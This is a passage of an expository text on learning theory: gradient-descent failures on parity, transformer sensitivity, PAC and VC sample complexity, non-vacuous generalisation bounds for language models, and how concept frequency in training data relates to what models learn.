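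*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this bound for the squared loss and for a family of classification losses. The bound holds for any architecture and any setting of the weights, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't help. With 50 switches there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ parities. The squared signal is then at most about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ of G², so the signal's typical size is at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ of G, which is about the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic on a number of size G. Real training also estimates the gradient from a sample of inputs, and with n random examples, chance shifts the estimate by roughly G/√n. The signal would stand out from this noise only when n approached 2⁵⁰.

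The same researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on randomly chosen parities of d switches. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 switches the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable training time. The researchers attribute the failure to uninformative gradients. Local minima, the usual explanation, don't seem to be the cause.

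The researchers proved in an appendix that these networks could express every parity on their inputs, but the trained networks still did no better than chance. An expressibility proof applies equally to an untrained network, so on its own it can't be evidence that a trained network has the concept.

A shortage of data doesn't explain the failure either. Each labelled example gives a linear equation about the hidden subset, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough to determine which of 50 switches belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving such equations, finds them in about 50³ = 125,000 operations.

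The theorem alone doesn't prove that training must fail, because it bounds only the gradient averaged over all inputs. To conclude that training fails, theorists also assume that every gradient contains a tiny error, which an adversary may choose. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 work doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from one or a few examples, cannot learn parity. A suitable algorithm can reconstruct the hidden subset from the gradients on individual inputs. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, likewise note that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent can in principle solve parity in polynomial time. An ordinary network may still fail, and the 30-switch experiment suggests that it will.

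### Sensitivity

Learning is hard in the 2017 theorem because the target could be any of very many parities. The argument no longer applies if the engineer knows in advance which bits determine the parity. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn the parity of the whole input. Transformers fail to learn even this parity, although Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer can express it.

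In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) try to explain these failures using a property called sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. They compare three functions: PARITY (is the number of ones even?), FIRST (is the first bit a one?) and MAJORITY (are there more ones than zeros?). For inputs of 101 bits, the functions compare as follows.

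| Function | Sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity zero | Do transformers learn it at moderate lengths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 101 on every input | none | no |
| FIRST | 1 on every input | none | yes |
| MAJORITY | 51 when the vote is 51 to 50, otherwise 0 | about 84% | yes |

A transformer's output tends to change little when one input bit flips, because attention gives each position a weighted average of information from all N positions. The flip usually shifts the activations that determine the answer by an amount of order 1/N. Layer normalisation, a later step, divides a vector of activations by the standard deviation of its entries, so it can greatly magnify this shift when that standard deviation is close to zero.

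Implementations normally add a small constant to the denominator, which caps the magnification. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this cap, no fixed weights can compute PARITY, or any other function whose answer depends on its input, with a fixed margin of confidence at every input length. Their main theorem covers the case without the constant, where PARITY is expressible, but only with weights that produce extreme magnification. For any given input, the weights that magnify enough occupy a small volume, which shrinks as inputs get longer. For nearly all weights, the effect of flipping a bit still falls to zero.

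Adding this up over inputs and lengths gives the theorem. With probability 1, a transformer with width D, L layers and random weights has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) inputs of sensitivity zero for every sufficiently large length N. For a width of 768 and 12 layers, that is about N²⁷. PARITY has no such inputs at any length, so the weights that compute it for all lengths have zero volume, and random initialisation almost surely misses them. A function picked at random from all Boolean functions has at least one input of sensitivity zero with a probability of only about 63%, so the theorem doesn't hold just because insensitive functions are more common.

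The researchers initialised transformers in four standard ways, with randomly chosen sizes and settings, and measured the sensitivity of the functions they computed. The sensitivities were concentrated near zero, even more than the theorem requires. The researchers then trained transformers on FIRST, MAJORITY and PARITY, on versions of these functions that depend on only a few of the bits, and on random languages. After training on FIRST, sensitivities clustered at 1, as they should, and after training on MAJORITY they clustered at zero and at half the length of the input. Transformers trained on PARITY did not reach the right sensitivities.

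Kövér and colleagues' theorem covers weights drawn at random. Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't establish their claim that PARITY is provably unlearnable for long inputs. To support the claim, they point out that Bayesian updating can never assign probability to a region that had none at the start, and they cite work that links the volume of a solution's region to how well trained networks generalise. But gradient descent isn't Bayesian updating, and it can converge on a region of zero volume if the slopes lead there, as they do to the lowest point of a bowl.

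FIRST shows the same weakness, because the theorem applies to it exactly as it applies to PARITY, yet transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem's "sufficiently large" inputs may be longer than any used in practice, as the researchers acknowledge. In the example above, the guarantee can't apply below about 200 bits, because N²⁷ exceeds the total number of inputs at those lengths. A lack of insensitive inputs therefore can't fully explain why transformers fail to learn PARITY at lengths where they learn FIRST. The two functions do differ in average sensitivity, which is 1 for FIRST and N for PARITY. Hahn and Rofin had already used this measure in 2024 to explain why some functions are hard for transformers.

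### Majority and other targets that training can find

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic via Gradient Descent*, claim that training fails on majority too. The inputs are d uniformly random bits, and the target is the majority vote of a hidden, randomly chosen subset whose size is proportional to d. The model may be any differentiable function whose gradients grow at most polynomially with d, and training may use polynomially many gradients. The number of examples is either a sufficiently high power of d or exponential in d. They conclude that the mean squared error stays close to 1, the same as for a model that always outputs 0.

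In this proof, the learner gets its gradients from an oracle. The oracle returns the true gradient only if it is close to the average over all possible subsets, and otherwise returns the average. The learner therefore never gets a gradient that would reveal the subset, whereas ordinary training doesn't withhold such gradients.

A single unit can learn a hidden majority over 25 of 50 bits in one step of gradient descent, because each relevant bit correlates with the answer. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the weights start at zero and the loss is squared, the slope for each weight is minus the correlation between its bit and the answer. That correlation is zero for a bit outside the subset. A bit inside the subset decides the majority whenever the other 24 tie, which happens on 16% of inputs, so its correlation is 0.16. One step therefore gives equal positive weights to the 25 relevant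 bits and zero to the rest, which makes the sign of the output equal to the hidden majority. If the gradient is estimated from 10,000 random examples, each slope is off by about 0.01, and the unit should still get more than 99% of inputs right.

The proof also assumes that two different majorities agree on half of all inputs, as two different parities do. But the majorities of two random groups of 25 bits out of 50 agree on about two thirds of inputs, because the groups share about half their bits. The paper gives no good reason to doubt that ordinary training can learn majority, and Kövér and colleagues' transformers did learn it.

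Training has also been proved to succeed in some cases. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" function. The teacher averages the vectors at K chosen positions, multiplies the result by a matrix, and may then apply a ReLU or a similar function. Such teachers include a convolutional layer with average pooling, a layer of a graph network in which every node has the same number of neighbours, and a function that selects certain tokens and averages them. The paper proves that gradient descent recovers both the positions and the matrix, and that the excess loss after T steps is of order 1/T.

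The positions are hidden from the learner, like the subset in the parity problem, and there can be just as many candidates. Unlike a parity, an average correlates with each value in it, so the slopes can show which positions matter before the model has found them all. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, unlimited data, and attention that depends only on position. Zhang and colleagues defend the last assumption by showing that the parts they left out barely changed when they trained the fuller version of the layer. They also report that the loss and weights converged as predicted in experiments on synthetic and real data that didn't meet all the assumptions.

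### Labels for the intermediate steps

Parity becomes learnable if the training data include answers to intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with small images, each containing one straight line that slopes up or down. The network received k images at once and had to output the parity of their slopes. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also gave the same architecture the correct slope of each image during training, it quickly reached a good solution to the same task in a run of 2,500 steps.

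Kim and Suzuki prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps. The model computes the parity of k bits by combining two values at a time. With eight bits, it first computes the parity of four pairs, then combines those four results into two, and finally into one. The loss counts errors at every step, and during training the model receives the correct results of earlier steps in place of its own, a method known as teacher forcing. A single gradient update is then enough to learn any hidden parity of this kind. They also prove that polynomially many updates aren't enough without the intermediate answers, again assuming that an adversary may slightly disturb the gradients.

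The improvement comes from making each search smaller. For a parity over 32 of 50 switches, there are about 18 trillion possible subsets, and the learner has only the final answer to tell them apart. Combining two values at a time takes 31 steps, and even the last step only requires finding the right pair among 80 earlier values, which leaves 3,160 candidates. Written steps therefore make the parity easier to learn, as well as letting a transformer of fixed depth express more.

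The theorem covers an easier problem than training an ordinary transformer, because the model's attention depends only on position and the fixed function after it already turns the average of two bits into their parity. Training only has to find the pairs. Kim and Suzuki also show that the model can learn without teacher forcing, in a logarithmic number of steps, if it uses additional data to check whether its intermediate results are informative.

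A model learning from existing programs gets the correct next token at every point, whereas a pass-or-fail test of a finished program gives it only one bit, which doesn't show where the error is. Zhao offers this as one reason models have learned to write code more reliably than they have learned most tasks from rewards alone.

Someone has to supply the intermediate labels, though. In the line experiment, anyone could label the slopes by looking at the images. In Kim and Suzuki's setting, the labels are based on a particular pairing of the hidden bits, so whoever prepares them must already know the subset that the model is supposed to find.

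## How many examples guarantee that a concept is learned

Suppose a vet records 20 yes/no attributes for each animal, such as "has horns" and "has a mane", and notes whether the animal is a cow. A learner must infer the vet's concept of a cow from these records. Even if it can search its whole hypothesis class, it will find many rules that fit a handful of records, and many of those rules will misclassify the next animal. Learning theorists calculate how many records are needed for any rule that fits them all to be almost certainly accurate on new animals.

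### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant set out the standard framework in 1984. The learner receives m examples, each an input x drawn independently from a distribution D and paired with its correct label c(x), and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a new input x from D. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) for a class of concepts if, for every concept in the class, every D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some finite number of examples gives h an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such number is the sample complexity. Valiant also required the number of examples and the running time to grow at most polynomially.

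The framework allows an error ε because the sample may miss rare inputs. It allows a failure probability δ because a random sample can be unrepresentative, for example if every cow the vet happens to see has horns.

The sample complexity of a finite class has a short derivation. Let H contain |H| hypotheses, including c, and let the learner output any hypothesis that gets all m examples right. A hypothesis is bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.05 and 100 examples, this bound is about 0.6%.

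The learner can fail only if at least one bad hypothesis survives all the examples. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so here it is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring that to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the vet's concept is an "and" rule, such as "has hooves and has an udder and does not have a mane". Each of the 20 attributes must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, so there are 3²⁰ rules, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives (21.97 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 532 examples. A rule that fits the examples is also easy to find. The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions and removes every condition that any cow in the examples fails to meet.

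The logarithm keeps the required number of examples low. Doubling the attributes to 40 squares the number of rules but raises the requirement only to 971 examples. With the original 20 attributes, lowering δ to one in a million raises it to 716. Improving accuracy has a larger effect, because halving ε doubles the requirement.

The bound covers only the number of examples and assumes the learner can find a concept that fits them. Hidden parities can also be identified from few examples, but gradient descent fails to find them.

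An error of 5% can also fall entirely on one kind of animal. If hornless cows make up 1% of the vet's records, a rule that misses all of them can still meet the guarantee. Excluding such a rule requires an ε below 0.01, which takes more than 2,650 examples.

### No free lunch

Now suppose the concept could be any function of the 20 attributes. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible checklists, and a function assigns yes or no to each, so |H| is 2 to the power of 1,048,576. The formula gives about 14.5 million examples, nearly 14 times the number of possible inputs.

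The formula is loose here. If all checklists are equally likely, a learner that memorises every answer and guesses the rest at random gets down to 5% error after about 2.4 million random examples. No method does better on average over all possible concepts. For any checklist the learner hasn't seen, each function that fits the records and answers yes can be paired with one that fits them equally well and differs only in answering no to that checklist. Every method is therefore right about unseen checklists half the time on average.

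The usual worst-case form of the no-free-lunch theorem states that for any learning method that sees fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there are a concept and a distribution over inputs for which the method's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The theorem doesn't apply to "and" rules because one record gives information about many unseen checklists. A single hornless cow removes the condition "has horns" and can change the answer for thousands of other animals. But the 532 examples guarantee nothing if the vet's concept isn't an "and" rule. Assuming that it is one is an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the same data. Every method that generalises has such a bias and succeeds on the concepts that suit it.

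### Infinite classes

A single unit with real-valued weights has infinitely many settings, so ln|H| is infinite and the formula gives no finite number of examples. In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the patterns of answers that a class can produce on a finite set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every pattern of yes and no on that set. Its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters.

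The single unit for the stairwell light outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. For the switch settings (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the sums are b, w₁ + b and w₂ + b. The engineer can choose the sign of each sum independently, so the unit can produce all eight patterns and therefore shatters these three inputs. It doesn't shatter all four settings, because it can't produce exclusive-or, which is one of the sixteen patterns. It can't shatter any other four points in the plane either, so its VC dimension is 3. The VC dimension of a unit with n inputs is n + 1.

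Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a concept class is PAC learnable under any distribution if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. They also showed that the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) is enough examples. For the unit with two inputs, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 3,851 examples. Hanneke showed in 2016 that the best learners need only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches a lower bound for every learner.

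The VC dimension of a class of functions can differ from its number of weights. The functions that output yes when sin(θx) > 0 have only one adjustable number, θ, but their VC dimension is infinite because a wave with a high enough frequency can produce any pattern of labels on suitably spaced points.

### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation multiplied probabilities, which is valid only if the examples are independent. If the cow app's 10,000 photographs were consecutive frames from a video of one herd, they would provide much less information than 10,000 independent examples.

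The error is also an average over D, the distribution that supplied the examples. The guarantee holds for every D, but only if D stays the same between training and use, so it doesn't cover distribution shift. For example, training on photographs from pastures doesn't guarantee low error on photographs from beaches.

The simple version assumes that the target is in the class and that all labels are correct. Otherwise, there may be no rule that fits every example. A different inequality shows that (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²) examples bring the training error of every rule within ε of its true error simultaneously. For the "and" rules, that is about 5,450 examples, ten times as many as before. The learner can then pick the rule with the lowest training error and know its true error to within ε, though even the best "and" rule may have a high error.

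### Large networks and vacuous bounds

Suppose the cow app runs a network with 11 million weights of 16 bits each, which allows at most 2 to the power of 176 million settings. The finite-class formula then requires about 2.4 billion photographs. Solving the formula for ε with the company's 10,000 photographs gives a guaranteed error rate of at most 12,200, but no error rate can exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is no better than what guessing achieves.

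Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that better arithmetic would not solve this. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. The same kinds of network also fitted the true labels when trained on those, and classified most new photographs correctly.

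A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class, the training error and the number of examples gives the same figure in both cases. No model can predict random labels better than chance, so the true error there is 90%, and the bound can't be much below 90% for the network that learned real categories either. A useful bound must also depend on which function training found.

One way to do this is to give every hypothesis a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with weights that add up to at most 1. In the proof, each hypothesis then gets its own share δP(h) of the failure probability, and ln(1/P(h)) takes the place of ln|H|. If functions with short descriptions get the larger weights, a network that compresses to C bits costs about C·ln 2, however many weights it had originally. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language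 Models*, give the classic bound of this kind as

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where R(h) is the true loss, R̂(h) the loss on the m examples, and Δ the range of the loss.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They counted each document as one example, so the number of examples, m, was small, and they had to compress the models so heavily that the output was ungrammatical. The 2024 work counts each token instead. Tokens in a document aren't independent, so its proof uses an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. The figures are still among the tightest published for models of this size. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode each token, and the top-1 error is how often the model's most probable next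 token is wrong.

| Model | Guaranteed loss (bits per token) | Loss from guessing | Guaranteed top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

A loss of 4.28 bits means the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 1 in 19, compared with 1 in 32,000 for guessing. The LLaMA2 figures are for versions with weights rounded to 2 bits, so the 7-billion-parameter model is about 14 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens of text, the square-root term adds about 6 percentage points to that model's top-1 error. It adds about 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, which is why the largest model has the weakest guarantee even though it fits the text best.

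The amount of text was the same for all three LLaMA2 models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studied the Pythia models, assuming that the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of weights. Under that assumption, the bounds tighten as the models get larger.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether simple word statistics could give such a guarantee. A Markov chain predicts each token from a table of what followed the last k tokens. Its bound rose from 10.5 bits for k = 1 to 15.3 for k = 2 and 22.4 for k = 4, because the table grows so fast. For GPT-2 models restricted to the same contexts, the bound fell from 11.1 to 9.0 to 7.9. The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on number sequences that were either generated by short formulas or random, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. The models lost the random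 sequences much sooner than the formula-based ones. A regularity takes fewer bits to store than a list of facts, so a network that has found the regularity gets a better compression bound.

The guarantee only covers new continuations of passages in the data set, though, not new passages. That suits antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and propose changes, but it suits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot constantly receives new passages. The researchers defend the measure by noting that most passages have many possible continuations, and that an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with GPT-2's accuracy on other tasks. That correlation is weak evidence, because GPT-2 came in only four sizes. The bounds also concern next-token prediction, and none of them guarantees that a model has learned a particular concept such as "cow".

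*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a learned dictionary instead of the more numerous weights. The small GPT-2 has about 24,000 such features. With 200,000 calibration samples, its bound was 14.84 bits, barely better than guessing, and with 32,000 samples it was no better than guessing. For Gemma-2B, a larger model, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. These guarantees are much weaker than those in the table, but they use far less text.

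If engineers leave a model's weights unchanged and only choose a prompt, the hypothesis class is the set of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and the finite-class formula gives about 4,240 examples for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the size of this space can make bounds vacuous on small data sets, and uses more informative weights P(h) instead. If ordinary wording took 3 bits per token to encode, a 20-token prompt would need only about 924 examples. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) addresses reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

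Testing a finished model on new examples is enough to estimate its error. Because the model is a single hypothesis chosen before the test, ln|H| is zero, and 93 correct answers in a row establish with 99% confidence that its error is at most 5%. Bounds from training data are more useful for explaining why training works and estimating how much data it will need.

The tightest bound in *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) also depends on held-out data. The researchers trained an ordinary image network on CIFAR-10 that got 5.84% of test photographs wrong. An existing bound based on the size of the weights guaranteed only that the error was at most 3.8 × 10²¹ percent, and another gave 90.6%, about the same as guessing. Their own method trains a second model whose error is easier to bound and counts how often the two models disagree on unlabelled photographs. The first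 model's error is at most the second model's error plus the rate of disagreement. This gave a guarantee of 17.4% when they trained the second model on a random part of the data and checked it on the rest, and 35.1% when they used its compressed size to bound its error instead.

### How many labels a representation needs

Sample complexity can also measure how good a representation is. Suppose a network trained on other data turns each photograph into 512 activations, and the company trains only one unit on top of them. That unit has VC dimension 513, so by Hanneke's result the company needs on the order of 10,000 labelled photographs, however many weights the network has. If one direction in the activations already separates cows from everything else by a wide margin, far fewer may be enough.

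Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose to measure this number directly. Let L(n) be the average loss on new examples of a simple predictor, or probe, trained on the representation with n labelled examples. The user chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The ε-sample complexity is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. The surplus description length adds up the excess loss on the way there:

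Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε).

If the loss is 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 after one, two, three and four examples, and ε is 0.1, the ε-sample complexity is 4 and the surplus description length is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. If two representations reach a loss of ε after the same number of examples, the one whose loss falls earlier has the smaller surplus.

Researchers usually compare representations by a probe's accuracy at one data size, but the ranking can depend on that size. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden parity. One representation is a single bit that gives the answer but is wrong, say, 10% of the time. The other is the raw switches. With 50 switches and 30 examples, the noisy bit gives 90% accuracy, while the raw switches give little better than chance. With 60 examples, the raw switches almost always allow a perfect score, while the noisy bit stays at 90%. If the target is 95% accuracy,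 the noisy bit never reaches it, so its ε-sample complexity is infinite.

The same reversal occurred on images of handwritten digits. The researchers compared raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
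|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder code | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |

With 60 labels, the autoencoder looks best, although no probe can classify the digits well yet. The ε-sample complexity is "more than 60" for all three representations, which correctly reflects that the data can't yet show which is best. In a larger test on parts of speech in a language model, one layer reached the target with 237,967 labels, another needed 474,838, and the lowest layer still hadn't reached it with that many.

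Mutual information, another common measure, has the opposite fault. It measures what a reader of unlimited power could learn from unlimited data, so no representation can score higher than the raw pixels, and an encrypted message scores as high as the plan it conceals. An ε-sample complexity is defined for a reader of limited power, and so is an encoded concept.

The comparison therefore depends heavily on how the probe learns. In the parity example, the raw switches are the better representation only if the probe uses Gaussian elimination. A probe trained by gradient descent would probably never learn the parity, so the noisy bit would be better at every practical data size. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the learning algorithm and suggest combining several. The target ε also needs care, because no representation can reach an ε lower than the noise in the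 labels allows.

For the cow app, the company could set ε at the error it will accept and choose the pretrained network that reaches that error with the fewest labels. But L(n) is an average over the company's evaluation photographs. If nearly all the cows in them stand on grass, a network that encodes only "green" will score well with very few labels, so the photographs have to come from the beaches, snow and dark barns where farmers will use the app.

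## How often a concept must appear in the training data

The sample-size formulas use the total number of training examples, although most examples are irrelevant to any one concept. A collection of 400 million captioned pictures may contain only a few dozen pictures of a rare breed of cow. Researchers therefore count how often a concept occurs in a model's training data and compare the count with what the model has learned. In language models, a simple internal representation of a factual relation appears reliably once its facts have come up a thousand times or more. In models trained on captioned images, accuracy on a concept rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in the concept's frequency. Small networks trained on arithmetic can switch from memorising answers to calculating them when the training set passes a certain size.

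### Facts in language models

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied when a language model comes to represent a factual relation linearly. A relation such as "plays the instrument" links a subject, Miles Davis, to an object, the trumpet. When the model processes "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer holds activations s for the subject, and the last layer produces activations o, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear steps lie between the two. The relation is linear if a single matrix W and a single vector b give

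o ≈ Ws + b

for nearly every musician.

W is estimated by averaging eight tables of slopes, one for each of eight subject-object pairs. Each table shows how much every entry of o would change if each entry of s changed slightly. The map is then tested by editing the model's activations. For example, inverting the map gives the change to Miles Davis's activations that should make the model predict Cat Stevens's instrument, the guitar. The causality score is the share of such edits that change the prediction as intended, so it tests whether the model uses the linear form, which a probe alone can't establish. A simpler score is how often the map and the model predict the same word, but it can be misleadingly high early in training, when a model often gives the same answer to everything.

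The researchers started with 25 factual relations, such as countries' capitals and people's mothers, and dropped one because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. Two of their three models, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, have public training data that can be reconstructed batch by batch. For these two, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They repeated the count for eight stages of training, from 41 billion tokens to the end. For the third model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, they had counts only for the whole data set.

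Causality correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred on average (0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Causality above 0.9 was treated as nearly perfectly linear. On average, relations reached that level above about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Smaller models may need more exposure, but three models are too few to establish this.

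In a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, 1,000 co-occurrences is one per 2 billion tokens, or very roughly one per 15,000 books. But the count seems to matter more than the rate. Relations that had passed 1,000 co-occurrences after only 41 billion tokens, 2% of the training, were very likely to have high causality already. To reach that count so early, a relation's pairs must co-occur about fifty times as often, once per 41 million tokens.

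The threshold is an average over a whole relation, not the number of mentions that a single fact needs. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although star and constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. Causality for that relation was 44%, so the model must have stored many of these facts in some form other than a linear map. Merullo and colleagues say that linear maps can also form below the threshold, so their closing remark that lower frequencies will not yield such maps is too strong.

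The evidence is also correlational, so frequent relations may be easier for other reasons. Nobody retrained the same model with some of the pairs removed, which would be very expensive. On eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation fell to 0.42. Co-occurrence is a poorer measure there, because a writer can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history".

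As a further check, the researchers tried to predict how often an object's name occurred in the training data from the quality of the linear map. When they fitted a predictor on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. When the predictor used only the model's accuracy and output probabilities, 42% were that close. Some estimates were far off, such as the one for the constellation Boötes, which was 346 times too high.

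Linear representations seem to have practical benefits. If a training text describes Mary's childhood in France but never gives her native language, a model may still infer that it is French. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found, across eleven models and 70 relations, that the facts that support such inferences tend to be the linearly readable ones.

A model's ability to recall a fact is less closely tied to how often the fact appears. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequency strongly predicted recall in many languages, from early in training onwards. But *LMEnt* (2025), which compared checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model 20,000 steps apart, found that the model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times between checkpoints and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than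 1,000 times. These results are inconsistent with a strict frequency threshold for recall. Repetition still helps a great deal. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found almost no accurate memorisation in fewer than about 35 passes over the data.

### Concepts in captioned images

CLIP, a type of model introduced in 2021, learns to match images with captions. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with candidate names such as "tench" or "goldfish" and picks the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the task. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues checked how often the supposedly new concepts had appeared in the training data. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted the training pairs in which both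 the caption and an automatic image tagger indicated the concept. They did this for ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate images from text.

Performance rose roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(n),

where n is the number of training pairs that contain the concept and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The table gives average classification accuracy, in per cent, for five of the CLIP models. The first four have the same architecture, and the last is larger.

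| Model and number of training pairs | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, 3 million | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B-16, 12 million | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B-16, 15 million | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| ViT-B-16, 400 million | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| ViT-L-14, 400 million | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

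The gains from one column to the next aren't equal, and in every row the last gain is larger than the first. From the second column to the last, the average gain per tenfold increase ranges from about 6 to 10 points across the rows.

If accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in examples, each gain requires ten times as many additional examples as the one before. Suppose a model recognises a rare breed of cow 66% of the time after 1,000 captioned pictures, and each tenfold increase adds 6 points. It then reaches 72% at 10,000 pictures, 78% at 100,000, 84% at a million and 90% at 10 million. The first 6-point gain takes 9,000 more pictures, and the last takes 9 million. Ten million pictures would be 2.5% of a collection of 400 million, for a single breed. The gains must also shrink eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

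This calculation assumes that adding pictures of a breed would move it along the line, but the data compare different concepts at different frequencies. Rare concepts might also be harder to recognize for other reasons. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Many of those concepts are particular bird species or aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart however often they appear. The gap was smaller for models with more capacity.

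The table also shows that a concept's own count explains only part of the result. For concepts with counts of 1 to 10, the same architecture scored 12% after 3 million training pairs and 52% after 400 million, presumably because it learned more about related things from the larger collection. Even concepts with a count of zero reached 52%, but the tagger misses some pictures, so some of these concepts may have appeared in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues left them out of their main plots for that reason.

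The trend remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million entirely synthetic pairs. Some curves dipped at very high frequencies. The researchers suggest this is because very common words are often ambiguous, like "watch" or "fly", or too broad, like "dog". Captions are also unreliable. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the caption and the image shared no listed concept.

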